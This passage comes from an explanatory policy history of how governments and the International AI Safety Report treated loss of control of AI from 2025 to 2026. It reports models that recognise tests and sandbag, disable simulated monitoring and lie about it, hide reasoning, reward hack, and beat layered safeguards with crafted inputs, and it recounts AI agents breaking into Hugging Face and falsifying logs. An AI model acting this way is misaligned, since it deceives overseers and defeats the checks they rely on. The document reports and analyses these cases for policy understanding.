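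The regulator's announcement of version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, gives other reasons for the document. It describes the first version as a way to carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, and the second as a response to a year of rapid technical progress. An official of the emergency response centre said the new version fitted "global trends in AI development" but did not mention Bengio's report.

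The Chinese wording also differs in referring to self-awareness, whereas Bengio had taken care not to attribute sentience to AI. Translation may explain some of the difference, but a drafter working from his list would probably have used terms closer to his. On the available evidence, the framework shows a government reaching a similar view without citing the report.

### One phrase with several meanings

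Counting how often officials use the phrase "loss of control" would give a misleading picture of Chinese policy. The framework also uses it for "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The concern there is that terrorists could use AI to learn how to build such weapons, which is misuse by people.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of "loss of control". The Chinese word, *shikong*, can mean that a machine fails to follow its rules or its users' wishes, or that people can no longer operate and manage it. The agent that ran to the coin's old position is an example of the first meaning. An official who expresses concern about *shikong* might therefore mean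 an ordinary malfunction, but the passage about AI vying with humanity for control clearly refers to something more than that.

### How seriously to take the framework

The framework covers nearly thirty risks but does not rank them by priority. According to Sheehan and Singer, China's binding AI rules have mainly aimed to control politically sensitive content, and Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk. Geopolitechs adds that China's lively academic debates about AI seem to have had limited influence on policy. Publishing the passage on loss of control does not commit a government to spending anything on the problem.

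However, the first version had practical consequences. Four months after it came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five planned grades, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

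Sheehan and Singer also asked whether the framework was written for foreigners. It has an official English translation, but the regulator released it at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. At the UN meetings, China presented a vaguer initiative on spreading AI through national economies. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's main audience was domestic, which makes it more likely to reflect what Chinese officials think. It therefore gives American analysts better evidence of those officials' views than a summit speech would.

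China's message to other governments had a different emphasis. The safety passage of its Global AI Governance Action Plan, presented at the World AI Conference in July 2025, called for risk assessments, testing and shared information about threats, without singling out loss of control. A Chinese-language study from Fudan University describes how China has followed up the plan by supplying open-source models, training people and building digital infrastructure in developing countries. Governments that worry about being left behind by AI have more use for this help than for a warning about systems that escape control.

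### The American documents

In June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute that Raimondo had announced at Bletchley into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre would still make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models. But Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also examine AI from rival countries for hidden flaws and help resist foreign regulation of American companies.

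Limiting the centre to demonstrable risks largely excludes loss of control. Both full reports found that no existing system could cause it, so nobody could have demonstrated it in 2025. In terms of Bengio's evidence dilemma, Lutnick chose waiting for stronger evidence over acting early, whether or not he had the report in mind.

The White House followed in July with *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as the AI Action Plan. It quoted Vance's speech in Paris but appears not to have cited Bengio's report, though part of the plan covers the same subject. The White House acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. It recommended research on interpretability, control and robustness because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake.

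Wanting reliable military tools and fearing loss of control of AI are both reasons to fund much of the same research, so they can support one budget. They would lead to different policies once the research fell behind AI capabilities. A military that only wants reliable tools can refuse to buy an unreliable one while companies keep building more capable models, but a government that fears loss of control would have a reason to slow that building down.

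The Commerce Department nonetheless kept its place on the report's panel, where Abby Warren was still the American nominee a month after Lutnick's change.

American officials could read in the documents, in English, that Chinese regulators thought AI might compete with humanity for control, but Chinese officials could find nothing comparable from Washington. In the first section's payoff example, concern visible on only one side would not have been enough for restraint.

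### The European definition

In July 2025, the EU published its Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the code as a voluntary way to meet binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models on the European market, which in 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies that follow the chapter must always assess four risks, including loss of control.

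*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) quotes the Code's definition of loss of control next to Bengio's. The Code defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Bengio's definition applies only once control is gone and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. Three hypothetical cases show where the two definitions differ.

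| Case | Bengio's definition | The Code's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model ignores one shutdown command in fifty, but its operators can cut the power | No | Probably, because shutdown commands are no longer reliable |
| A system has copied itself to servers that nobody can find | Yes | Yes |
| People could switch off the system that runs a country's payments but do not dare to | Perhaps, as passive loss of control | Probably not, because they still have the ability |

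The Code defines the first kind of failure more broadly, with good reason. A regulator wants companies to respond when control starts to become unreliable, whereas Bengio was describing the scenario that such responses are meant to prevent. The third case is more of a problem because, if regulators read the definition narrowly, a company could satisfy it while its customers became dependent on systems they no longer supervised.

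The definition's wording differs so much from the report's that it is not evidence that the EU borrowed from the report. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January report, were also among the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety provisions. Their knowledge of the research very likely affected those provisions, but it would have done so even without the report.

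The Code also allowed the EU to legislate without deciding which of Bengio's three camps of experts was right about the likelihood of loss of control. Companies must assess that risk whether the regulator thinks it implausible or likely.

### Britain and other governments

Britain made more practical use of the report than any other government in 2025, though mostly by continuing to produce it. In February it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the report's secretariat remained there. Britain passed no law on frontier AI that year, so ministers had no occasion to cite the findings as a reason for one.

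The Australian government publicised the January edition on a summary page. The page lists the Australian organisations that contributed, including the Gradient Institute, and gives the report's view that people can get AI's benefits safely only if someone understands and manages the risks. The government announces no policy based on that view.

The report cited official documents more often than they cited the report. In the November Key Update, Bengio and colleagues described how governments had begun to set rules and guidelines for general-purpose AI. Their examples included the EU's Code, China's Framework 2.0, a G7 and OECD reporting scheme, South Korea's Basic Act on AI and a guide from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. They gave no American example. They did not claim that any of these governments had relied on the report, and they thought it too early to judge whether the measures would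 work.

### The Singapore Consensus

In 2025, researchers made the clearest use of the report's text on loss of control. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out their conclusions. Section 1.7 repeats the report's definition of loss of control almost word for word, along with its distinction between active and passive loss of control and its unusual term "control-undermining capabilities". It also quotes in full the report's sentence on the three camps of experts.

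Song and colleagues then argued that such wide disagreement called for better ways of assessing the risk, a conclusion Bengio had left open. They suggested estimating the chance that each promising method of control would succeed. One candidate is nested oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. If each of three steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. Such estimates would begin to supply the numbers missing from the January report, although nobody yet knows the real figure for any step.

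They also looked for research that competitors could share without revealing much. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash harms the whole industry. Similarly, a country that discovered a new AI system could help criminals anywhere might gain by warning its rivals. Sharing a technique for drawing out the dangerous ability would be riskier, since the recipient could use it.

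The text repeated the report's account of the risk but did not independently confirm Bengio's findings. Bengio sat on the eight-person planning committee that wrote the first draft, and Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the January report, helped coordinate the writing. The committee also included Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng, China's nominee to Bengio's panel, was among the contributors. Researchers in both rival countries therefore contributed to the text.

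No government signed the Consensus, and its contributors took part as individuals. Singapore came closest to endorsing it, as two officials of its Infocomm Media Development Authority coordinated the writing and staff from its digital ministry and cybersecurity agency contributed. Other contributors worked for the EU's AI Office, the OECD, or the safety institutes of Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. The Chinese contributors came from universities and research institutes, some of them state-run, but not from ministries. No contributor came from a US federal agency, though one worked for New York City's technology office.

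Song and colleagues described Bengio's report as "backed by 33 governments". The figure seems to include the EU, the UN and the OECD as governments, and it counts nomination to the panel as backing. The group kept working after 2025. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, again covers how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Its contributors include staff of ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, whereas the 2025 list included no one from China's largest technology companies.

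### What the October update added about control

The first Key Update, published on 15 October 2025, reported that AI agents had become more independent since January. On one set of software and reasoning tasks, the best systems could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. Agents were much less impressive in realistic settings, where the best completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% in a simulated software company.

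The most important finding about control was that, in a few laboratory studies, models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Some gave misleading results, for example by performing worse than they could. Bengio and colleagues wrote that such behaviour makes it harder to predict what a system will do after release, and so could raise the risk of losing control of it.

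They were careful not to overstate the evidence. Other research had found that these abilities were not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm in real use, and most of the studies used artificial conditions. A model that behaves differently in a test also doesn't necessarily have a hidden goal. It may have learned that test questions call for a certain kind of answer.

Even so, the finding is awkward for any government that relies on testing, as both the EU's Code and the new American centre do. When a model passes a test for dangerous behaviour, the result is good evidence that it is safe in similar situations if models can't recognise tests, but weaker evidence if they can, because a dangerous model might then pass too.

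Newer models offered a possible remedy because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and people or other programs can read those steps. In October, Bengio and colleagues cautioned that the written steps do not always match how the model reached its answer. By November they had also warned that if a developer trains a model using feedback on its suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to conceal the reasoning while still producing the unwanted result. Developers may therefore have to leave some bad reasoning uncorrected to keep it visible.

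### What the November update added about oversight

The second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. It described how developers had begun to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that one could catch what another missed. They could monitor the hardware, the user's requests, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its outputs.

The benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If each of three safeguards misses one dangerous output in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If the same trick defeats all of them, they will still miss one in ten. Bengio and colleagues cited research showing that attacks designed to break each layer in turn could get through several layers.

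Developers' own figures showed that attackers who tried ten times could use specially designed inputs to make a model ignore its safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that stopped 93.3% of them would produce this result, because 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but the calculation shows why a success rate that sounds high may be inadequate for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

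People also have trouble keeping up with agents, which can act quickly in complicated environments. Some developers had started to require users to approve an agent's plan before it acted. Approval slows the agent down, and a company or an army competing with rivals will be tempted to drop the requirement. Dropping it would be a step towards the passive loss of control that Bengio had described in January. The update contains no evidence on how often users read the plans they approve.

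By November, at least 12 companies had published or announced plans for testing and controlling their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. They included companies from the United States, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. Many of the measures were voluntary, and one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently, with the worst record on promises to protect models from theft. The plans often did not specify how much risk was acceptable, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had broken its own rules.

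The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models, and the gap was shrinking. Researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models before release, but others could undo this by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. A company or government that holds back a dangerous model may therefore gain less than a year before anyone can download something similar. This limits what the United States could achieve alone, since Chinese developers release many open-weight models. Sheehan and Singer noted that Framework 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of such models, though it proposed little more than better assessment.

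### The search for a permanent home

According to the UK government's page for the January edition, Britain agreed to run the secretariat until the participating countries chose a long-term host, and Bengio stayed on as Chair for 2025 under the same agreement. None of the hosts Pouget and colleagues had considered in 2024 took over during the year. The United States and China would have struggled to agree on one, since China favoured bodies open to every country and the new administration in Washington was suspicious of international AI governance. In August, the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel, which gave China the universal forum it had asked for at Bletchley.

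Meanwhile, the report became slightly less tied to Britain. It moved from the UK government's website to its own. Five of the 13 secretariat members listed in November came from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montréal, and the other eight worked for the AI Security Institute in London.

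## The second report, without an American nominee, February 2026

Bengio published the second full report on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before governments met in New Delhi. Twenty-nine countries had nominated someone to its Expert Advisory Panel, down from 30 in 2024 because the United States did not nominate anyone. China kept its place, so for the first time only one of the two rivals had an official nominee.

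### What the United States did and did not do

Around the launch, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report, although American officials had commented on earlier versions. The founding rules ask governments only to name an adviser, not to sign the report, so the United States probably did not want to appear on the list of nominating countries. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American nominee, did not respond to a request for comment.

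The United States left the panel at some point in the seven months before publication. On 4 July 2025, the UK government's list still named Abby Warren of the Department of Commerce. The Key Updates of October and 25 November both put the panel at 30 countries, which suggests that the United States left after the second. This is weak evidence, because neither update names the countries and 30 may be a count of seats. The July list also had 30 countries, although Australia and the Philippines had yet to nominate anyone. By February both had done so, and the Australian government had chosen Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national research agency.

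The usual description of the panel makes the American departure easy to miss. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the nominees came from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is accurate, since 29 countries plus the UN, the EU and the OECD make 32. But a quick reader could take it to mean more than 30 countries. Bengio gives the exact number of countries on his website.

Americans outside government still did much of the work. At least ten of the writers worked at American universities or the Carnegie Endowment, and the senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 companies that reviewed drafts. The report therefore lost little American expertise, but it lost its formal link to the government of the country where most leading AI developers have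 their headquarters. China, by contrast, had a government nominee, but no Chinese companies reviewed drafts.

One possible explanation is that the United States was leaving international bodies in general. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that President Trump had ordered withdrawals from several organisations and that his AI Action Plan opposed letting such bodies create frameworks for governing AI. But Bengio's report sets no standards and recommends no policies, so this explanation fits only loosely.

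American officials may also have disliked the content. The previous summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the government's AI testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and parts of the second report are about risks that nobody has demonstrated. However, Lutnick's examples included cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the report has substantial sections on all three.

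No American statement settles the question. In 2024 Ireland's nominee stayed on the panel and published his objections at the back of the interim report. If that option still existed, the United States could have done the same, and China would have learned which findings the US government rejected.

### A narrower scope, with scenarios and forecasts

Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to "emerging risks", which they defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. Some, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, were already causing harm, while others were uncertain but could be severe. The edition covers eight risks, including loss of control.

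They gave two main reasons for narrowing the scope. The first was that governments face the evidence dilemma most acutely where scientific understanding is weakest, so a careful review is most useful there. The second was that the new UN Panel could look at AI's broader effects on society, and Bengio wanted to complement its work. The decision went against the Irish nominee, who had asked in 2024 for more attention to human rights. It brought the report closer to the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on frontier AI, though the governments at Bletchley had also been concerned about human rights and fairness.

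The other change was the addition of scenarios and forecasts, meant to help policymakers think about the future. The OECD contributed four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Progress might stall if developers ran short of data or energy, or speed up dramatically if AI systems began to accelerate AI research. Bengio's team also developed probabilistic forecasts of AI capabilities with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that collects and studies predictions.

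A rough calculation shows how far apart these futures are. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it grew by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. This matches their findings for programming, where agents had gone from reliably completing some tasks that take a person under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour. Four more years at the same rate would multiply the half hour by 2^(48/7), or about 116, so by early 2030 agents would reliably complete some tasks that take a person 58 hours, or about seven working days. Under stagnation they would still be limited to tasks of about half an hour, and under acceleration they would complete 58-hour tasks well before 2030.

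The forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, not whether people will lose control of them. Two governments could therefore accept the same forecast and still disagree about the danger if one trusts the safeguards more.

### The definition and the limit to active loss of control

In section 2.2.2, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". In the executive summary, they kept the 2025 wording, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The definitions agree in most cases, but not if, for example, a government could retake control of a system only by switching off most of the country's data centres for a month. The newer wording would cover this case because regaining control would be extremely costly, but the older wording would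 not because the government would have a clear path.

The section covers only active loss of control. The new edition's section on human autonomy partly covers the passive kind, which comes from people handing over decisions, and most of its evidence is about individuals. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

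These studies suggest how passive loss of control might begin, but they do not show whether a ministry or an army would delegate decisions it could not later take back.

### The three conditions

An active loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control and tend to use that ability harmfully. People would also have to deploy these systems where they had the opportunity to do so.

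Bengio and colleagues listed seven relevant abilities, compared with ten in 2025. The seven include acting on long plans, deceiving people and evading oversight, but not cyberattacks or AI research, which the new report covers elsewhere. Experts still did not agree on which combination would be enough. A system would have to use several of these abilities together, over long periods and in the real world, and no system was close to doing so.

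A system might be prone to undermine control because someone had instructed it to. Bengio and colleagues added that some users might want to free AI systems from restrictions for ethical reasons, a motive that was becoming more plausible as people grew attached to chatbots. As before, researchers worried more about misalignment.

Deployment environment was the main addition. Bengio had touched on it in 2025, and he and his colleagues now identified three important features.

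- Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI system deals with, such as a power grid or a financial network.
- Access covers the resources and channels it can use, such as the internet or rented computers.
- Permissions are the actions it has authority to take, such as running code or moving money.

The same model could be much more dangerous in one job than in another. A customer service chatbot has little opportunity to copy itself, but an agent that manages cloud computers might be able to start new ones and copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, onto them.

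Governments can act on the deployment environment before anyone has solved misalignment. A ministry could limit what AI agents may do in the power grid this year, even though nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent has no unwanted goals. A rival government could read the rule but would have trouble checking whether anyone obeyed it. Bengio and colleagues noted that keeping AI out of critical work may also mean losing some of its benefits.

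Limits of this kind could make a government that trusts its own rules lose interest in an agreement with its rival. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI gains the necessary abilities, a 40% chance that a system with those abilities would use them against people, and a 50% chance that someone then deploys it where it could succeed. The chance of losing control is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12%. Strict rules on access and permissions might halve the last of these chances, which would reduce the total to 6%. With the payoffs from the first section, racing alone would then be worth 0.94 × 5 − 0.06 × 5, or 4.4, which is more than the 4 a government gets from mutual restraint.

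The government might be wrong to trust these rules. Bengio and colleagues warned that organisations deploying AI may cut back on slow or expensive safeguards because they expect a lasting advantage from moving early. Competition could therefore weaken the rules that led the government to race. If it pushed the chance of a dangerous deployment back up to 50%, the risk would return to 12% and racing alone would be worth only 3.8.

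### What the laboratory evidence supported

Bengio and colleagues found that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks.

Researchers had nonetheless seen early forms of several relevant abilities in laboratories. In some experiments, models disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In others, they scored lower on ability tests when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions. Such experiments show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The researchers had set up the situations, in one case by telling a model to reach its goal "at all costs", and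 the models usually made basic mistakes or got caught.

The results still changed how Bengio talked about the risk. He told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and that nobody could be "in total denial" now that some empirical evidence existed. The experiments support this modest claim.

The experiments also added to the doubts about safety tests that the October update had raised. Models now regularly recognised when someone was testing them, and had become better at reward hacking, or finding loopholes that earn a high score without doing the intended task. This complicates Bengio's reassuring finding, because developers rely on tests to learn what their models can do.

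The finding does not depend on safety tests alone, however. Developers and their customers want agents that can finish long jobs and had been trying hard to get them, so agents that failed were much more likely to be incapable of the work than to be hiding an ability. The difficulty will grow once agents succeed at long jobs, because people will have to judge from tests and monitoring whether a capable system is also trustworthy.

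Bengio and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to determine reliably whether the abilities and tendencies seen so far would develop into a risk of loss of control, and they did not claim to know how soon that might happen. They also found it difficult to say how capable a model must be before governments should require safeguards.

### What moved across the three editions

The table compares how each edition treated loss of control.

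| | Interim report, 2024 | First full report, 2025 | Second full report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
| Conditions | No fixed list, but four abilities would add to the danger | A system can undermine control and uses that ability | Capability, propensity and deployment environment |
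| Active or passive | Includes people handing over control, without using these terms | Defines both, but mostly discusses active | Active only |
| State of the evidence | Theory, case studies and early experiments; no known system poses a significant risk | Rudimentary abilities in tests; no meaningful risk of active loss of control | More laboratory demonstrations, and models that recognise tests; no immediate risk |
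| Expert disagreement | Opinions range from implausible to likely | Implausible, likely, or modestly likely but severe enough to matter | Implausible, or likely enough to matter given the severity |
| Probability of losing control | None given | None given | None given |

The evidence changed the most. In 2024 Bengio relied heavily on mathematical models of idealised agents, but by 2026 he could cite experiments on commercial AI models. The conditions also became more useful to policymakers, who can influence where AI systems operate and what they may do there.

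In the second report, Bengio and colleagues grouped the experts who thought loss of control likely with those who thought it only modestly likely, so readers could no longer tell that some considered it likely. But they explained more clearly than before why experts disagreed. Some who doubted that there would be a catastrophe thought AI would never gain the necessary abilities, while others expected monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The discovery that models can recognise tests is a reason to doubt that monitoring would work, but it doesn't affect the argument about abilities.

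None of the three editions gave a probability of losing control of AI, and all of them found that existing systems could not cause it. AI advanced a great deal between May 2024 and February 2026, so the finding covered different systems in each edition, and a government that quotes it should check which ones. Events later in 2026 soon made parts of the latest edition out of date.

### The reception in China and elsewhere

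The Chinese government kept its nominee but appears to have made no public statement about the findings. The state-run China Daily reported in February on a seminar where two of the writers, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, explained the new edition. Clare said that they now had "a lot more empirical evidence" than at the time of the Bletchley summit.

The newspaper also said that the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States had both signed, laid the foundation for the series. This claim gives the Declaration too much credit, because the Declaration does not mention a report, but it presents the project as something both rivals helped to begin. Coverage in a state newspaper suggests that Beijing was comfortable with publicity for the report at a time when Washington did not want its name on it, although such coverage is not an endorsement.

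Liu and Yuan (2026), research assistants at a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, also discussed the new edition in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. They described it as a comprehensive summary and asked whether the world had become safer since the first edition or faced a more complex situation. Because they worked for a university, their commentary does not show the government's opinion either.

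British and Indian ministers welcomed the report in forewords and in the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, for Britain, said the report would help ensure "a strong scientific evidence-base" for decisions. Ashwini Vaishnaw, for India, praised "if-then" commitments, which trigger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability. An if-then commitment on loss of control would need an agreed trigger level, which Bengio and colleagues had found difficult to specify.

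The press release mentions fake images, biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not the report's section on loss of human control over AI. The closest of its six highlights is a warning that some models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

Bengio expected little from governments in the short term. He told Transformer that progress in AI was still much faster than progress in managing its risks, which put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He did not expect treaties from the New Delhi summit but hoped it would help countries coordinate informally.

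### The New Delhi declaration

Bengio opened an hour-long session on the report at the AI Impact Summit on 20 February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) lists Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, among the speakers. Two of the report's American senior advisers, Lee Tiedrich and Alondra Nelson, also took part. Bengio said the rapid rise of autonomous agents was a notable change since the 2025 edition.

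The governments did not mention the report, frontier AI, misalignment or loss of control in their joint declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They used the word "voluntary" ten times and never used "risk" or "safety". On security, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and supported technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry.

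In New Delhi the governments did promise to "foster shared understanding" of how AI "could be made to serve humanity", whereas the Bletchley Declaration had used a similar phrase about a scientific understanding of AI's risks. They said this work would complement "existing international and other initiatives", which could include Bengio's report, but they named none.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already omitted the report, which had been published a week earlier, so nobody seems to have removed it during the final negotiations. The draft's wording was almost the same as the final text's, including the passage on security.

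Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported on 21 February that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration. The ministry's list now has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Of the 29 countries with a nominee on Bengio's panel, only Nigeria and Turkey are not on it.

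China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the first from these summits to have both countries' support since Bletchley. The text offered something to each. Much of it is about giving developing countries more access to AI, which China had long asked for. Washington had reportedly wanted existential risk, the environment and the United Nations kept out of the Paris statement. Of these, the New Delhi declaration touches only on the environment, through AI's demands on energy and natural resources.

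In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American endorsement showed that the AI industry approved of it. The emphasis on voluntary measures supports her reading, but it does not prove that companies influenced the text. Governments with very different interests can also agree on vague promises because these require nothing of them.

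The endorsements are even less informative about loss of control than the signatures at Bletchley. In 2023 both rivals at least accepted that "issues of control" could bring substantial risks. In New Delhi neither had to take a position on the subject, so neither could learn anything about the other's position.

Less than three weeks after the report came out, the United States joined 89 other governments in a declaration that favoured the voluntary, industry-led approach to AI it already preferred. It was therefore still willing to support some international texts on AI, and its reasons for leaving Bengio's panel were probably more specific than a general retreat from cooperation. It has not said whether they concerned the report's findings, its scope or Britain's role in producing it.

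## Incidents, the UN Panel and the US–China talks, March to December 2026

Parts of the second report were soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues had found no immediate risk of loss of control, and one of their main reasons was that agents failed at longer tasks. They had also written that the length of the tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### How the findings on agents aged

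METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert would take to finish it. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN body that Bengio now co-chairs, published a chart of METR's results. The chart showed that the length of task that AI models could complete had doubled every 6.6 months in the earlier years and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

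The February figure was a fair average for the whole period, but it is a poor guide to the next few years if the recent pace continues. If the length of task that agents can reliably complete doubled every seven months, it would grow from half an hour in early 2026 to 58 hours by early 2030. If it doubled every 4.6 months, it would reach 58 hours in the autumn of 2028 and about 690 hours, or roughly 17 working weeks, by early 2030. Nobody knows which rate will hold, and the UN Panel's summary gave a range of four to seven months.

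The finding that agents fail at longer tasks should also be read more narrowly. In October 2025, the best agents had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a little over two hours. By May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours with its current tasks.

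These were well-defined software tasks, and in July the UN Panel still listed complex, multi-step projects among AI's weaknesses. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but succeeded less often when it took eight. The Panel cautioned that models had improved since those tests. February's finding probably still held for open-ended work, but it no longer held for a programming job that takes a working day.

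AI models had also become better at cyberattacks. The best score on CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. One model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers withheld such models from the general public and gave them first to selected organisations, so those organisations could repair their software.

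### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, during a safety exercise, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, put the number of agents at nearly 700. According to OpenAI, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company traced it to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. METR examined the agents' behaviour and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

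On the public evidence, the break-in does not meet the report's definition of loss of control, because people still had a way to stop the agents. The agents operated outside the limits OpenAI had set, and for a week after the attack ended the company didn't know they were responsible, but it moved to contain them once it knew. Nobody supervised the agents properly for some days, which is a serious failure. The incident fits the EU's definition better, because that covers humans losing the ability to direct a model reliably.

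The break-in is more damaging to February's finding that no system was close to combining several dangerous abilities over long periods in the real world. That finding looks too strong, because the agents at Hugging Face attacked a real company over three days, worked together and covered their tracks. They were still well short of an escape, as they are not known to have resisted being switched off or to have copied themselves to computers that OpenAI could not reach.

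The break-in is a poor basis for forecasting how often agents would hack systems in ordinary use. It was a single incident, and it happened during an OpenAI cybersecurity exercise, where hacking is less surprising than it would be in customer service. These facts offer limited reassurance, because the break-in had a real victim, whereas the victims in the February report's laboratory experiments were simulated. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

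Bengio cited the summer's events at a September meeting at UN headquarters, according to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). He listed three conditions for serious risk, which closely match the three in the February report. He said the danger was autonomous systems pursuing goals that nobody chose and that often go against instructions, "as we've seen last summer".

He also made a stronger claim than any edition of the report. He said that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will be smart enough to get through people's defences. This was his own opinion, and it depends on two conditions. He expects researchers to prevent the second, since he also said that alignment is solvable. A government that wanted the missing probability of losing control would still have to estimate how likely both conditions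 are.

At the same meeting, 22 countries led by Norway and Finland called for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and work towards an international verification mechanism. Haoliang Xu, a senior UN official, compared the agents to a human intruder. If a person had bypassed a government's controls, he said, "we would not dismiss this as unexpected behavior".

### The UN Panel's mandate and members

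The General Assembly created the UN Panel through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, member states adopted the resolution by consensus, meaning that none of them asked for a vote. China and the United States therefore both let it pass, though this doesn't show how much either wanted it.

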